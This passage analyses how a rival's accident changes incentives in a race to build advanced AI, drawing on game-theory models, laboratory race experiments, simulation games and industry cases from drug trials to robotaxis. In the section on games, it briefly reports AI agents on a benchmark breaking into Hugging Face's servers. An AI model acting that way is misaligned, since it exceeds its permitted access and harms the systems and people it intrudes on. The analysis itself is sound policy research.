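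These steps also make a partial repair risky. If an accident raised the estimated risk to 21 percent and a hurried fix lowered it to 16 percent, both states would go back to deploying at their limit, and the overall chance of disaster could be higher than without the fix. *Safety Not Guaranteed* calls this risk compensation, and suggests that researchers sometimes wait to share safety work until it makes a large difference. When enmity is higher, the states become cautious only at higher levels of risk.

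The states in this model learn by waiting rather than by watching each other's accidents, and any disaster ends the game. An extension closer to the accidents considered here lets the harm fall mainly on the state that deploys the technology. The same patterns appear, although a state no longer has to rush to stop its rival from causing a disaster that would harm both.

### Does the size of a shared disaster matter?

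An accident may also convince everyone that a disaster would be worse than they thought. As described earlier, Tan finds that this belief doesn't slow a race between equally safe rivals.

Comparing two payoffs shows why. V is the value of AGI and, as before, I is the cost of deploying it, p the probability that it is safe and D the cost of a disaster. If the winner takes everything, then

payoff from deploying first = pV − (1 − p)D − I

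payoff from letting the rival deploy = −(1 − p)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so deploying first is better whenever pV is greater than I. With I = 1 and p = 0.8, the threshold is V = 1.25, as before.

As a result, both sides deploy even though they expect to lose by it. At D = 2 and a value just above 1.25, deploying is worth about −0.4, but letting the rival deploy is worth exactly −0.4. A developer with no rival would wait until V reached 1.75, when it could expect to gain from deploying. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 1.75 the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this region, which extends to 2.25 if D doubles to 4.

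This depends on the assumption that if A holds back, B will deploy at once and be just as likely to cause a disaster. Holding back then costs A the prize without making A any safer. A small extension, which is not in Tan's paper, shows how much depends on this. Let x be the probability that B deploys if A holds back, and suppose that nothing happens for now if neither deploys. A should then deploy once V reaches

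[I + (1 − x)(1 − p)D] / p

| Chance that B deploys if A waits | A's threshold when D = 2 | A's threshold when D = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0% | 1.75 | 2.25 |

D cancels out completely only in the top row. In every other row, a worse disaster makes A wait longer. The bottom row has the same form as Tan's account of nuclear deterrence, in which holding back preserves the peace, so the full cost of a war is a reason to hold back.

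The models in which fear leads to restraint all assume that holding back can reduce the danger. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, the leader lowers the hazard by slowing down, so a high enough hazard rules out racing. They also show that a firm can pause alone and benefit from its rival's wish to avoid a disaster. Tan assumes the opposite about B. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, B may also wait, and both will know more later. In the one-shot model, B can overtake only by taking more risk than A.

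B's accident can change which of these assumptions fits. While B is close behind, A may be right to think that waiting would only hand B the prize. If the accident clearly stops B for a year, x falls to zero for that year and the size of a disaster starts to matter. An accident that doubled D would raise A's threshold from 1.25 to 2.25 if it also stopped B, but would leave it at 1.25 if it didn't.

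The accident also changes what A thinks of B, and this can work against caution. Using the probabilities from the start of this section, suppose A gives B an even chance of being careless. One accident raises A's estimate of the probability that the method is dangerous from 20 to 35 percent, and that B is careless from 50 to 74 percent. Fear of the method makes A want to wait, but distrust of B, as in Tan's formula, makes A want to deploy first, and this effect grows with D.

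### Which part of the incentive an accident changes

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan divides the incentive to race into parts, so we can see which of them an accident changes. Each lab compares the value of a month with a hurdle. The value of a month is how much one more month of delay lowers the total hazard, and the hurdle is the reduction the lab requires before it will accept that delay. A lab keeps adding delay until the value of a month falls to the hurdle.

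For N equal labs, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an early finish improves a lab's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Labs that coordinated would have a hurdle of only r. The rest has two sources. Each lab ignores the harm that its speed does to the others, which adds (N − 1)r, and each can take the prize from the others by finishing sooner.

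The table gives the hurdle for lab A in Gan's illustrative calibration. The middle column comes from an extension of Gan's model that treats a setback as a four-month delay in B's finish.

| Percent a month | Three level labs | B set back by four months | B leaves the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Harm to others that A ignores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.50 | 7.47 | 4.50 |
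| Total hurdle | 8.25 | 8.22 | 5.00 |

A setback that B survives hardly changes A's incentive to race, since A still has to beat C and might still lose to B. The incentive changes much more if a competitor leaves the race. The hurdle then falls to 5.0 only if the total hazard at a given pace stays the same with fewer labs. If each lab adds a fixed hazard, the hurdle falls only to 7.5.

Greater fear makes each month of delay seem to remove more danger, without changing how much it must remove to be worthwhile. If every lab raises its estimate of the hazard by a fifth, each month seems to remove a fifth more danger. Gan's figures imply that a 21 percent rise in the estimated hazard would be enough to make the labs halve their research, from 50 to 25 percent of their computing power. That corresponds to a rise from only 75 to 81 percent in the chance of catastrophe they expect at full speed.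 They would then take 22 months instead of 18, and if the original estimate was correct, the true chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 66 percent.

An accident lowers the chance of catastrophe more when it frightens every lab. If one lab cuts its research to 10 percent, its two rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 46 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 percent. If all three cut to 10 percent, the chance falls to 52 percent. The features that make an accident informative to every lab, such as a shared method and a trusted investigation, therefore matter more than how badly it frightens any one lab.

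The size of the contest part is less certain than it looks in the table. Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to research, then sets κ at whatever value makes that the equilibrium, so the contest part is whatever discounting and ignored harm can't explain. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same method gives a total hurdle of 1.7 percent a month, of which the contest makes up a little under 1.0 percentage points.

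Fear also slows the labs only because they expect to use the extra time to learn. A month of delay lets safety research advance before the labs reach more dangerous capabilities, but it also keeps existing models in use for another month. Gan finds that if the labs learned nothing about safety during the delay, neither racing labs nor coordinated ones would slow down. In that case, a higher estimate of the hazard would give them a stronger reason to hurry through the dangerous period. An accident that nobody can explain could have this effect if it convinces the labs that the technology is dangerous and that more research won't make it safer.

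## Laboratory experiments on racing ahead and falling behind

The models make different predictions about a leader whose rival falls further behind. In the one-shot model the leader uses the wider margin to be safer, while in the dynamic model it may keep racing. Experiments can show what people do when they race each other for real money. Nobody seems to have run one in which a rival has an accident mid-race, but several experiments bear on either the risk effect or the margin effect.

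### A race game with setbacks

The main experiment builds on the race game in *To regulate or not*. Two players race to complete a number of steps, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Playing UNSAFE instead of SAFE saves a small cost each round and raises a player's speed from 1 to s. But a player that always plays UNSAFE has a probability p of a setback that erases everything it has gained.

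If the prize is much larger than the earnings along the way, two UNSAFE players win it s times as fast as two SAFE ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Everyone is therefore better off playing SAFE when

p > 1 − 1/s

But players in the model copy whoever earns more, and an UNSAFE player beats a SAFE one. Suppose half the population plays each way. A SAFE player gets half the prize against another SAFE player and nothing against an UNSAFE one. An UNSAFE player gets the whole prize against a SAFE player and half against another UNSAFE one. That is three times as much in total, and it arrives s times as fast, so SAFE play spreads only when

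p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If s is 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, UNSAFE play spreads even though everyone would earn more without it.

A rival's setback could spread safe behaviour through the same copying. Player A copies player B with probability

1 / [1 + exp(−β(B's earnings − A's earnings))]

where β measures how strongly players respond to differences in earnings. With the paper's main values, and no chance that outsiders expose unsafe work, A earns 51 per round by racing SAFE against another SAFE player. If B has played UNSAFE, won and earned 152, A is almost certain to copy B. If B has had a setback and earned nothing, the chance is 0.6 percent.

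In that calculation, A can react to what happened to B in one race. In the model, players instead compare average earnings, which already account for setbacks. When p is 60 percent, an UNSAFE player averages 61 against a SAFE one. This is still more than 51, so UNSAFE play keeps spreading no matter how many setbacks players see. The model has no margin effect either, because a SAFE player that loses the race gets no prize even if the winner then has a setback.

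One variant does let a player lose speed during the race. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) lets a SAFE player slow a rival that has just played UNSAFE, but doing so also slows the SAFE player. If the penalty is large enough to stop both players, SAFE play prevails everywhere between the two thresholds. But the player that imposes the penalty always plays SAFE by assumption, so the variant can't show how a leader would use a rival's lost speed.

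*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) studies another variant, in which players race against and copy only their neighbours in a network. When everyone has the same number of neighbours, the results hardly change. When a few players have far more connections than the rest, UNSAFE play becomes much rarer. An accident that made one of these well-connected players careful might therefore spread caution further than the same accident would if it happened to a player with few connections.

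### The 2026 experiment

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a platform that pays study participants, to play a version of this game online. Their main analysis covers 338 of them. Each participant ran a company in a race against one other participant.

A SAFE move advanced a player by 1 step and an UNSAFE move by 1.5. An UNSAFE move also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after the fifth each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

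Only a player who won or tied could have a setback, and that player then lost all earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 percent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen UNSAFE. A winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen UNSAFE in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing those earnings. Each player could see the other's moves, progress and accumulated risk throughout the race.

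Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play SAFE more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict UNSAFE play. Neither prediction held. From the second round on, people chose UNSAFE 56 percent of the time at both risk levels.

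The figure was 64 percent in the 10 percent group, so people did respond to a much larger difference in danger. But this comparison is less reliable because Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group and 43 percent in the 90 percent group. The difference between groups is also no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for nationality and other characteristics.

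These results, the experiment's closest evidence on the risk effect, suggest that increasing an already high risk may not change behaviour. But each participant knew the maximum risk from the start, so the experiment compares people who faced different risks rather than testing how people react when they learn that the risk is higher than they thought.

### What the rival did and who was ahead

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. They estimated from 2,888 decisions how the previous round affected the odds of an UNSAFE move (the chance of UNSAFE divided by the chance of SAFE).

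The clearest pattern was that people matched their rival. If a player had just played SAFE, an UNSAFE move by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would choose UNSAFE next by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). That would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent. If B became more careful after its accident, A might therefore do the same without changing its own view of the danger.

The effect of being ahead depended on what the players had done in the previous round. If both had played SAFE, each step of lead lowered the odds of playing UNSAFE by 26 percent (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). This effect changed if the leader had played UNSAFE (interaction 0.466, p = 0.011). Adding the coefficients gives the following estimates.

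| Previous round | Change in the odds of UNSAFE per step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both played SAFE | −26% |
| Only the rival played UNSAFE | −8% |
| Only the player played UNSAFE | +19% |
| Both played UNSAFE | +23% |

Leaders who had been careful became more careful as their lead grew, as the one-shot theory predicts, but leaders who had been cutting corners did not, which is closer to what the dynamic theory predicts. If this holds for AI companies, the effect of a rival's setback depends partly on how careful the leader was beforehand.

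The evidence that careful leaders ease off is fragile. The result is not statistically significant if the analysis leaves out each player's first move (p = 0.113), and it narrowly misses significance in the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered (p = 0.064). Their estimate of a single effect of being ahead across all situations was slightly positive and not significant. Rounds in which both players chose SAFE were also a minority, since people chose UNSAFE 58 percent of the time.

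A more serious problem with reading these estimates as a margin effect is that players could get ahead only by playing UNSAFE more often than their rivals. People who like to play UNSAFE will therefore tend both to be ahead and to keep playing UNSAFE. Controlling for the first move removes some of this tendency but probably not all of it. A rival's accident, by contrast, widens the leader's margin without any action by the leader.

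The rules also gave leaders an added reason to be careful, because losers could not have a setback. For a player who is certain to win a ten-round race in the 90 percent group, each UNSAFE move gains only 1.4 points but adds 9 percentage points to the risk of losing about 115, an expected loss of about 10. A player who is certain to lose gets the same 1.4 points at no risk. In the 10 percent group, the winner's expected loss from each UNSAFE move is only about 1.2 points, so even a certain winner does better by playing UNSAFE. Unlike the losers in this experiment, an AI company that is behind can also have an accident, as B did.

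And, as noted earlier, any setback came only after the last round, so nobody saw a rival's accident during the race.

### Leads that players did not earn

Experiments on patent races avoid one of these problems because the experimenter can decide who starts ahead. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), 94 people played 470 races in pairs. Each player needed 16 points of knowledge to win a prize of 20. In every round, a player could buy no points, one point for 0.2, or two points for 0.8. If both players invested, each received an extra point.

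Some pairs started level, and in others one player had a head start of two or four points. Comparing these races is a little like comparing a race before and after an accident that sets one player back two points. The model is a version of the 1983 patent race by Fudenberg and colleagues, described earlier.

The table gives the average investment per round, from 0 to 2. The prediction for leaders and followers applies when the gap between them is at least two points.

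| Position at the start of the round | Prediction | Long races | Short races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| Ahead | 1 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| Behind | 0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The order is as predicted, but the differences are much smaller. Leaders invested only 11 or 12 percent less than level players, though in theory they should invest half as much. Some of these leads were only one point, where the theory allows more effort, and the extra point for joint investment gave followers a reason to stay in. Still, followers kept investing even though players who started ahead won about 95 percent of the time. An accident that leaves one developer clearly behind may calm a race less than the theory suggests, because the follower may not give up.

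*Racing with uncertainty: A patent race experiment* (Zizzo, 2002) tested the Harris and Vickers model in which progress depends partly on luck. Contrary to the theory, leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and the race did not turn into a near-monopoly as the gap widened. Luck may explain part of the difference from Kassab and Xie's results, since a follower who might get lucky has more reason to keep trying.

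An accident that breaks a tie between AI developers could also make a joint slowdown less likely, if developers behave like the players in a 2005 experiment by Silipo. Kassab and Xie describe the experiment, in which players could choose to do their research together. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate than players who started apart, although they tended to stop cooperating as they approached the finish.

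These patent races involve no danger, so they measure effort rather than caution. Tournament experiments come closer because they let people choose how much risk to take. Fernández Domingos and Han review this work and report that people often gamble more when they are unlikely to win and when the winner takes a larger share. This suggests that the developer that had the accident may be the one to worry about, since it has fallen behind and may see a gamble as its best chance.

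### Simulation games

Simulation games give players more options than a laboratory race does, but with much weaker experimental control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. The sessions ran from September 2020 to July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 players. Four teams represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, and a facilitator decides what happens.

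In the observed games, no team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator almost always offered that choice explicitly. Many players knew about AI risk, and at least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance. Teams playing companies talked to governments about safety but often neglected it in their own research.

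This could mean that competition overwhelms people's concern about safety, or it could be an effect of the game. Deployment usually comes on the last turn, so a team that waits has no later turn in which to benefit, and no real person is harmed if the AI turns out to be unsafe. Some teams did slow down earlier, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that pausing before the most advanced stage often led to better outcomes.

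In quite a few sessions of the games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, often through hacking and sometimes by military force. The race models leave out this response and allow a follower only to chase, wait or give up. If a follower can also attack, an accident that sets it further behind may give the leader a new reason to slow down or offer guarantees, because the follower may now see an attack as its only way to avoid defeat.

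In some games of Intelligence Rising, China blockades or invades Taiwan, which slows research at American companies by cutting off many of their chips. These one-sided setbacks slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the teams trust one another less. But they were hostile acts, so they gave the teams no evidence about whether AI was dangerous. A dice roll determines whether the most advanced systems are safe when a team deploys them, so the accident again comes at the end.

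The evidence consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. They filled in written records for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and their rulings shaped what happened in each game.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) shows how much an AI judge's rulings can affect the outcomes of an exercise. Players attempted actions, and the judge set the minimum dice roll they needed to succeed. When the AI judge set that number freely, having it rule again on the same actions with the same rolls changed 14 to 16 percent of the outcomes. When it started from a rulebook and could only adjust the number, 3 to 6 percent changed.

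### Games in which one side has an accident

Epstein's exercise is about a real accident in July 2026, when AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The exercise has seven roles, including the company that had the accident and its rivals, and covers six months in six turns. The nine runs that Epstein analysed contain no evidence about how rivals would react, because every role followed a fixed script.

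In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), two language models each control a state in a simulated nuclear crisis and choose how far to escalate. The models react to each other's accidents, in which a state escalates further than its model chose. These accidents happened on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games.

After an accident, the model responsible received a private notice and a prompt to consider telling its opponent. No model explained that the escalation was unintended, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate aggression. After one accident by Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude's actions did not match its signals, but attributed this to Claude's character and did not consider a malfunction.

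This resembles the problem of blame in an AI race only loosely. An accidental escalation threatens the opponent, while B's accident in an AI race mainly sets B back. The nuclear game also has no technology race in which a player could use a wider lead. People, or newer models, might interpret accidents differently.

### An experiment that would test the question

A direct test could keep most of the 2026 experiment but move the accident to the middle of the race. Two players, A and B, would race for four rounds. B would then have an accident that both could see, and the race would continue for at least six more rounds. Experimenters would measure how often A chose UNSAFE after the accident.

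To separate the risk effect from the margin effect, an experiment should include some accidents that change only what A knows and others that change only the distance between the players. Participants could know from the start that the maximum risk is either 10 or 90 percent, with equal probability. The experimenter would then randomly assign pairs to four groups.

| Group | B's loss | What A learns about the danger |
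|---|---|---|
| No accident | None | Nothing |
| Margin effect only | Two steps | Nothing, because a coin toss caused the accident |
| Risk effect only | None, because B gets its steps back | The maximum risk is probably 90% |
| Both effects | Two steps | The maximum risk is probably 90% |

In the last two groups, the accident would be nine times as likely if the maximum risk was 90 percent as if it was 10 percent. By Bayes' rule, A should raise the probability of the more dangerous version from 50 to 90 percent, which raises the average maximum risk from 50 to 82 percent. Asking A for its estimate before and after the accident would show whether A failed to draw that conclusion or drew it but did not act on it.

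Two other rules would have to change. Both winners and losers should face the risk of a final setback, so that leaders have no special reason to be careful. And the accident should strike the leader in half the races and the follower in the other half, because the theories make different predictions for the two cases.

The experiment would need nearly 1,100 people. The difference in UNSAFE play between the 10 and 60 percent groups in 2026 was about a third of a standard deviation, and an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size between any two groups would require about 136 pairs in each group. Testing accidents at leaders and followers separately would double the total.

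Another version could test whether blame affects A's reaction to the accident by comparing cases where B had played SAFE in every earlier round with cases where B had always played UNSAFE.

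## Records of other industries and the space race

Companies in other industries often see a rival fail partway through a race and must then decide what to do next. No laboratory experiment has yet reproduced that decision. Company records show what real firms do when large sums are at stake, but unlike in an experiment, more than one thing usually changes at once.

### Failed drug trials

Drug development is an exception, because researchers can separate the effects of learning from those of competition. If a rival's drug for the same disease fails but works differently, a company has one less competitor and has learned little about its own drug. If the failed drug works in the same way but treats another disease, the company gets a warning about its own drug but has as many competitors as before.

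In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) used this difference to study about 10,600 drug projects between 1997 and 2014. Each project is one drug for one disease, and all had reached phase II, the first major test of whether a drug works in patients. Only about 16 percent of such projects end in an approved drug. Two projects share a technology if their drugs act on the same molecule in the body in the same way, for example by blocking it.

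Krieger measured how often companies dropped a project in the two quarters after a rival's failure, and compared this with the rate for projects of the same age, for the same disease, whose rivals had not recently failed. On average, companies dropped 1.2 percent of active projects each quarter.

| The rival's failed drug | Change in the rate at which companies dropped their own project |
|---|---|
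| Same disease, same technology | +109% |
| Different disease, same technology | +17% |
| Same disease, different technology | −5% (not statistically significant) |

When a drug failed, what its rivals learned from the failure affected them more than the reduced competition did. If the failed drug shared both their target disease and their technology, rivals became twice as likely to quit, even though they had fewer competitors and a bigger potential market. At the average rate, that is a rise from 1.2 to about 2.5 percent a quarter.

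The rise in the first row is also much larger than the other two combined. If the effects of a shared disease and a shared technology added up, the rise would be about 12 percent. Krieger's explanation is that a failure reveals more when the disease is the same, since doctors accept side effects for some illnesses that they would not accept for others. Companies may also pay more attention to a failure close to their own work.

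A rival's failure can give a company reason to stop similar work, as a case from 2018 shows. After Incyte's cancer drug epacadostat failed, NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a drug that blocked the same enzyme, and said the competitor's failure was part of the reason. Bristol-Myers stopped three trials of another such drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion deal.

Krieger's checks make it unlikely that the pattern arises mainly because similar drugs fail at about the same time for the same reason, without companies learning from each other. Companies were no more likely to quit in the three quarters before a rival's announcement. The results also hold for projects in their first six quarters of phase II, when most companies would not yet have had their own results, since the median trial takes ten quarters.

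The margin effect does appear in markets with fewer rivals than the median, where companies became less likely to drop a project after a competitor with a different technology failed. Losing one of two rivals changes a company's prospects far more than losing one of twenty. Only a few companies compete at the frontier of AI, so Krieger's average, which shows almost no margin effect, may understate the effect among them.

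Companies that had entered phase II before the failed rival reacted at least as strongly as those that had entered after it. But companies with projects in phase III, the last stage of trials, showed no significant reaction to phase II failures, because they already had better evidence about their own drugs. An AI leader that has tested a more capable system than its rival's might dismiss the rival's accident for the same reason, but it would have less justification if its own tests were poor.

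Krieger also found that companies dropped projects about 24 percent more often when many others were working on the same technology. One interpretation is that companies start riskier projects when they expect to learn from others' results, which resembles Keller and Rady's encouragement effect.

The total effect of this learning was modest. Krieger estimates that without it, companies would have ended about 5 percent fewer projects and run 1,683 more quarters of trials, at a cost of more than $2 billion. Companies reacted strongly to the closest kind of failure, but only for about six months, and only about a tenth of projects ever had a rival fail in this way.

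### Recalls that rivals exploit

Makers of medical devices react quite differently to their rivals' recalls. In *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, Ball, Macher and Stern (2019) compared US recalls with the dates on which companies submitted new devices to the regulator. They separated incremental devices, which resemble products already on sale, from major ones.

An increase of one standard deviation in a company's own recalls over the previous two years was associated with submitting its next incremental device 75 days later. An increase of one standard deviation in its rivals' recalls was associated with submitting it 42 days earlier. The average gap between submissions was about 160 days. The response was strongest in markets with few competitors.

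In 2005 Guidant recalled several of its best-selling implantable defibrillators after patients died. It didn't submit a new model for six years. Its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new models soon after the recall.

Device makers speed up after a rival's failure, while drug companies retreat. To explain the device makers' response, Ball and colleagues point to gross margins that often exceed 80 percent, which can make the reward for moving into a rival's market larger than the risk. The kind of failure probably matters too. A drug that fails in phase II casts doubt on an unproven idea, whereas a recalled device usually belongs to a type that already works, so rivals have less reason to doubt their own devices.

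There is some evidence of caution when the products are closest. When rivals had more recalls of the same product, firms submitted incremental devices about 13 days later. They submitted major devices much earlier, but that result deserves less weight because it comes from only 191 submissions.

A later version of the study, *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, narrows the finding to companies with a broad range of products and companies with publicly traded shares, which sped up by a little over two weeks after rivals' recalls. A company apparently needs spare resources or pressure from investors to exploit a rival's trouble, and the largest AI developers have both. The same version found no sign that the timing of a submission after a recall predicted the product's quality, so hurrying did not clearly lower quality in this industry.

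Rivals can also respond by spending more on safety. Akari, Chatterjee and Higgins, in *Don't Throw the Baby Out With the Bathwater*, found that firms hit by a problem with a product increased their research and invested more in the safety of existing products. Their competitors appeared to learn from this and made similar investments. People hope AI companies will respond this way, and doing so doesn't require a competitor to leave the market or slow down.

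### When customers blame the whole industry

A company can lose business after a rival's accident even if it has done nothing wrong itself. In 2007, American authorities announced a wave of toy recalls, mostly because of lead, and nearly all the toys came from China. Freedman, Kearney and Lederman (2012), in *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, found large losses at manufacturers that had recalled nothing. In the 2009 working paper version, they estimated that these manufacturers' Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys fell about 25 percent compared with 2005.

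The cause was a practice that most of the industry shared. Parents who read about lead paint on one company's toys could reasonably suspect every toy from China. In a poll that October, 45 percent of American adults said they would avoid Chinese-made toys. The 25 percent is a rough figure, since toy fashions change and nobody can know what sales would have been without the recalls. But book sales were flat that year and video game sales rose by about 43 percent, so a weak economy is an unlikely explanation.

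An airline's crash can help or hurt its rivals. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, studied the share prices of airlines that had not crashed. They reasoned that if passengers switched airlines, those serving the same markets as the crashed airline should gain, while a general fear of flying would hurt all airlines. They found evidence of both effects.

Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013) found that after an airline crash, rivals' shares fell if many people died and rose if few did. A small accident looks like one airline's problem, but a large one attracts so much coverage that people worry about flying itself.

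The same pattern holds for aircraft makers. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025), in *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, studied eight non-fatal events in the first half of 2024, including the loss of a door panel in mid-flight. Boeing's shares fell, while those of its rivals Airbus and Embraer rose. Airlines with many Boeing aircraft also lost value, although they don't compete with Boeing. Earlier research that Cró and colleagues review found that after a crash, a manufacturer's shares kept falling if its aircraft might have been at fault, and recovered if not.

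| Event | Where the fault seemed to lie | Rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Toy recalls, 2007 | A practice common to the industry | Lost sales |
| Air crashes with many deaths | Flying in general | Lost share value |
| Air crashes with few deaths | One airline | Gained share value |
| Boeing incidents, 2024 | One manufacturer | Gained share value |

Share prices and toy sales show what investors and customers expect, not what rivals do. A rise in Airbus's shares shows that investors expected Airbus to profit from Boeing's trouble, and so that Airbus had something to gain by pressing its advantage. It doesn't show that Airbus built aircraft faster or with less care.

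Airlines often don't exploit a rival's crash. *Mutual forbearance, representativeness heuristic and airline safety* covers American crashes from 1984 to 1997 and finds no sign that large airlines started price wars against large rivals that had crashed. One explanation is that each airline expects the same restraint after a crash of its own. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety, even though it may be the most important quality they offer. Advertising a rival's crash would also remind an airline's own passengers that planes can crash.

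### Driverless cars after Uber's crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona, the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. Uber stopped its tests in North America. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia halts self-driving tests in wake of Uber accident* (2018) reported that eight days after the crash Arizona suspended Uber's permission to test on public streets, and that Uber decided not to renew its California permit.

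Many of Uber's competitors were running similar tests, and their reactions to its accident varied. Fortune (2018) listed three in the Phoenix area alone: Waymo, Intel and General Motors' subsidiary Cruise.

After the Uber death, Toyota paused its self-driving tests on American public roads, citing the emotional well-being of its test drivers, according to Gardner Business Media's *Toyota Suspends U.S. Tests of Self-Driving Cars*. It continued testing on closed tracks in the United States and on public roads in Japan. Ford and General Motors made no changes. BMW said the accident would not affect its project, according to AFP's *Toyota suspends self-driving car tests after Uber death* (2018).

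Nvidia, which makes chips for driverless cars, suspended its public road tests worldwide about a week after Uber's crash. Computerworld's *Nvidia suspends self-driving tests after Uber accident* quotes Nvidia's reason, to "learn from the Uber incident". The Drive's *Nvidia suspends self-driving car tests in response to Uber crash* adds that Hyundai promised to move more cautiously and that the startup nuTonomy paused its tests in Boston at the city's request.

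These pauses are weak evidence of a risk effect. Toyota cited its drivers' feelings, and nuTonomy was following a request. Nvidia's stated reason fits a risk effect best, but Nvidia also supplied Uber with technology and had its own reputation to protect. Its shares fell 7.8 percent on the day its pause became public. None of the three companies was about to launch a taxi service, so they lost little by pausing.

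Waymo, which most people in the industry considered the leader, did the opposite. Its chief executive, John Krafcik, said within a week that he was confident Waymo's cars would have handled the situation. On 27 March, nine days after the crash, Waymo announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguar cars for its service. The crash can't have caused the deal, which would have taken months to negotiate, but it didn't delay the announcement either. Waymo started a paid service near Phoenix that December.

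Krafcik and his competitors had to judge the crash long before the National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the cause in November 2019. The board blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, and Uber's poor management of safety. Uber's software had also not been designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings. Most of these failings were particular to Uber, so Waymo's confidence turned out to be reasonable, though Waymo had a commercial motive to express confidence whether or not it was justified.

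### Waymo after Cruise's accident

By 2023 Waymo and Cruise were the two main robotaxi companies in the United States. That August, California allowed both to charge for driverless rides at any hour throughout San Francisco. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

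| Date | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California suspends its driverless permits | |
| 26 October 2023 | Halts driverless service in every city | |
| January 2024 | | Asks California for permission to expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco Peninsula |
| February 2024 | | Recalls the software of 444 cars after two minor collisions |
| 1 March 2024 | | Receives the permission |
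| 14 March 2024 | | Begins offering free public rides in Los Angeles |
| 25 June 2024 | | Opens its San Francisco service to everyone |
| 10 December 2024 | General Motors stops funding its robotaxi work | |

Cruise's accident in 2023 didn't slow Waymo down. Waymo never paused, and it was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024 and twice that by August. It had already announced its plans for Los Angeles in 2022, so these dates can't show whether it expanded faster to take advantage of its rival's setback.

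Waymo could carry more passengers without weakening its precautions, and it had a strong reason to keep them because it had just seen what one bad accident and a loss of official trust did to its closest competitor. Regulators also held it back, with California putting its expansion request on hold in February before granting it.

Several competitors paused after Uber's crash, but Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, did not pause after Cruise's. One reason may be that Cruise's accident was easier to blame on the company. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise's cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Its officials said they had not at first seen video of the dragging. A company's failure to be candid with a regulator is not evidence about its competitors' software. Unlike the companies that paused in 2018, Waymo also had a working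 business by 2023 and could have lost paying customers by stopping.

Cruise's end fits the theory of patent races, in which a follower that falls far enough behind gives up. Within three months of the accident, Cruise lost its permits, its chief executive and about a quarter of its staff. When General Motors stopped the funding a year later, it cited the cost of expanding and an increasingly competitive market. Waymo's progress during Cruise's absence was part of that competition. Uber took a similar path, resuming limited tests nine months after its 2018 crash and selling its self-driving division in 2020.

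### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

Both sides in the race to the Moon had fatal accidents within three months of each other. On 27 January 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in their capsule. On 24 April, the cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed.

The United States was ahead at the time of the fire. Since March 1965, it had flown ten crews in its Gemini programme, while the Soviet Union had flown none. The fire therefore set back the leader and gave the follower a chance to catch up. NASA stopped all crewed flights and redesigned the capsule. The Soviet Union launched Komarov 12 weeks after the fire.

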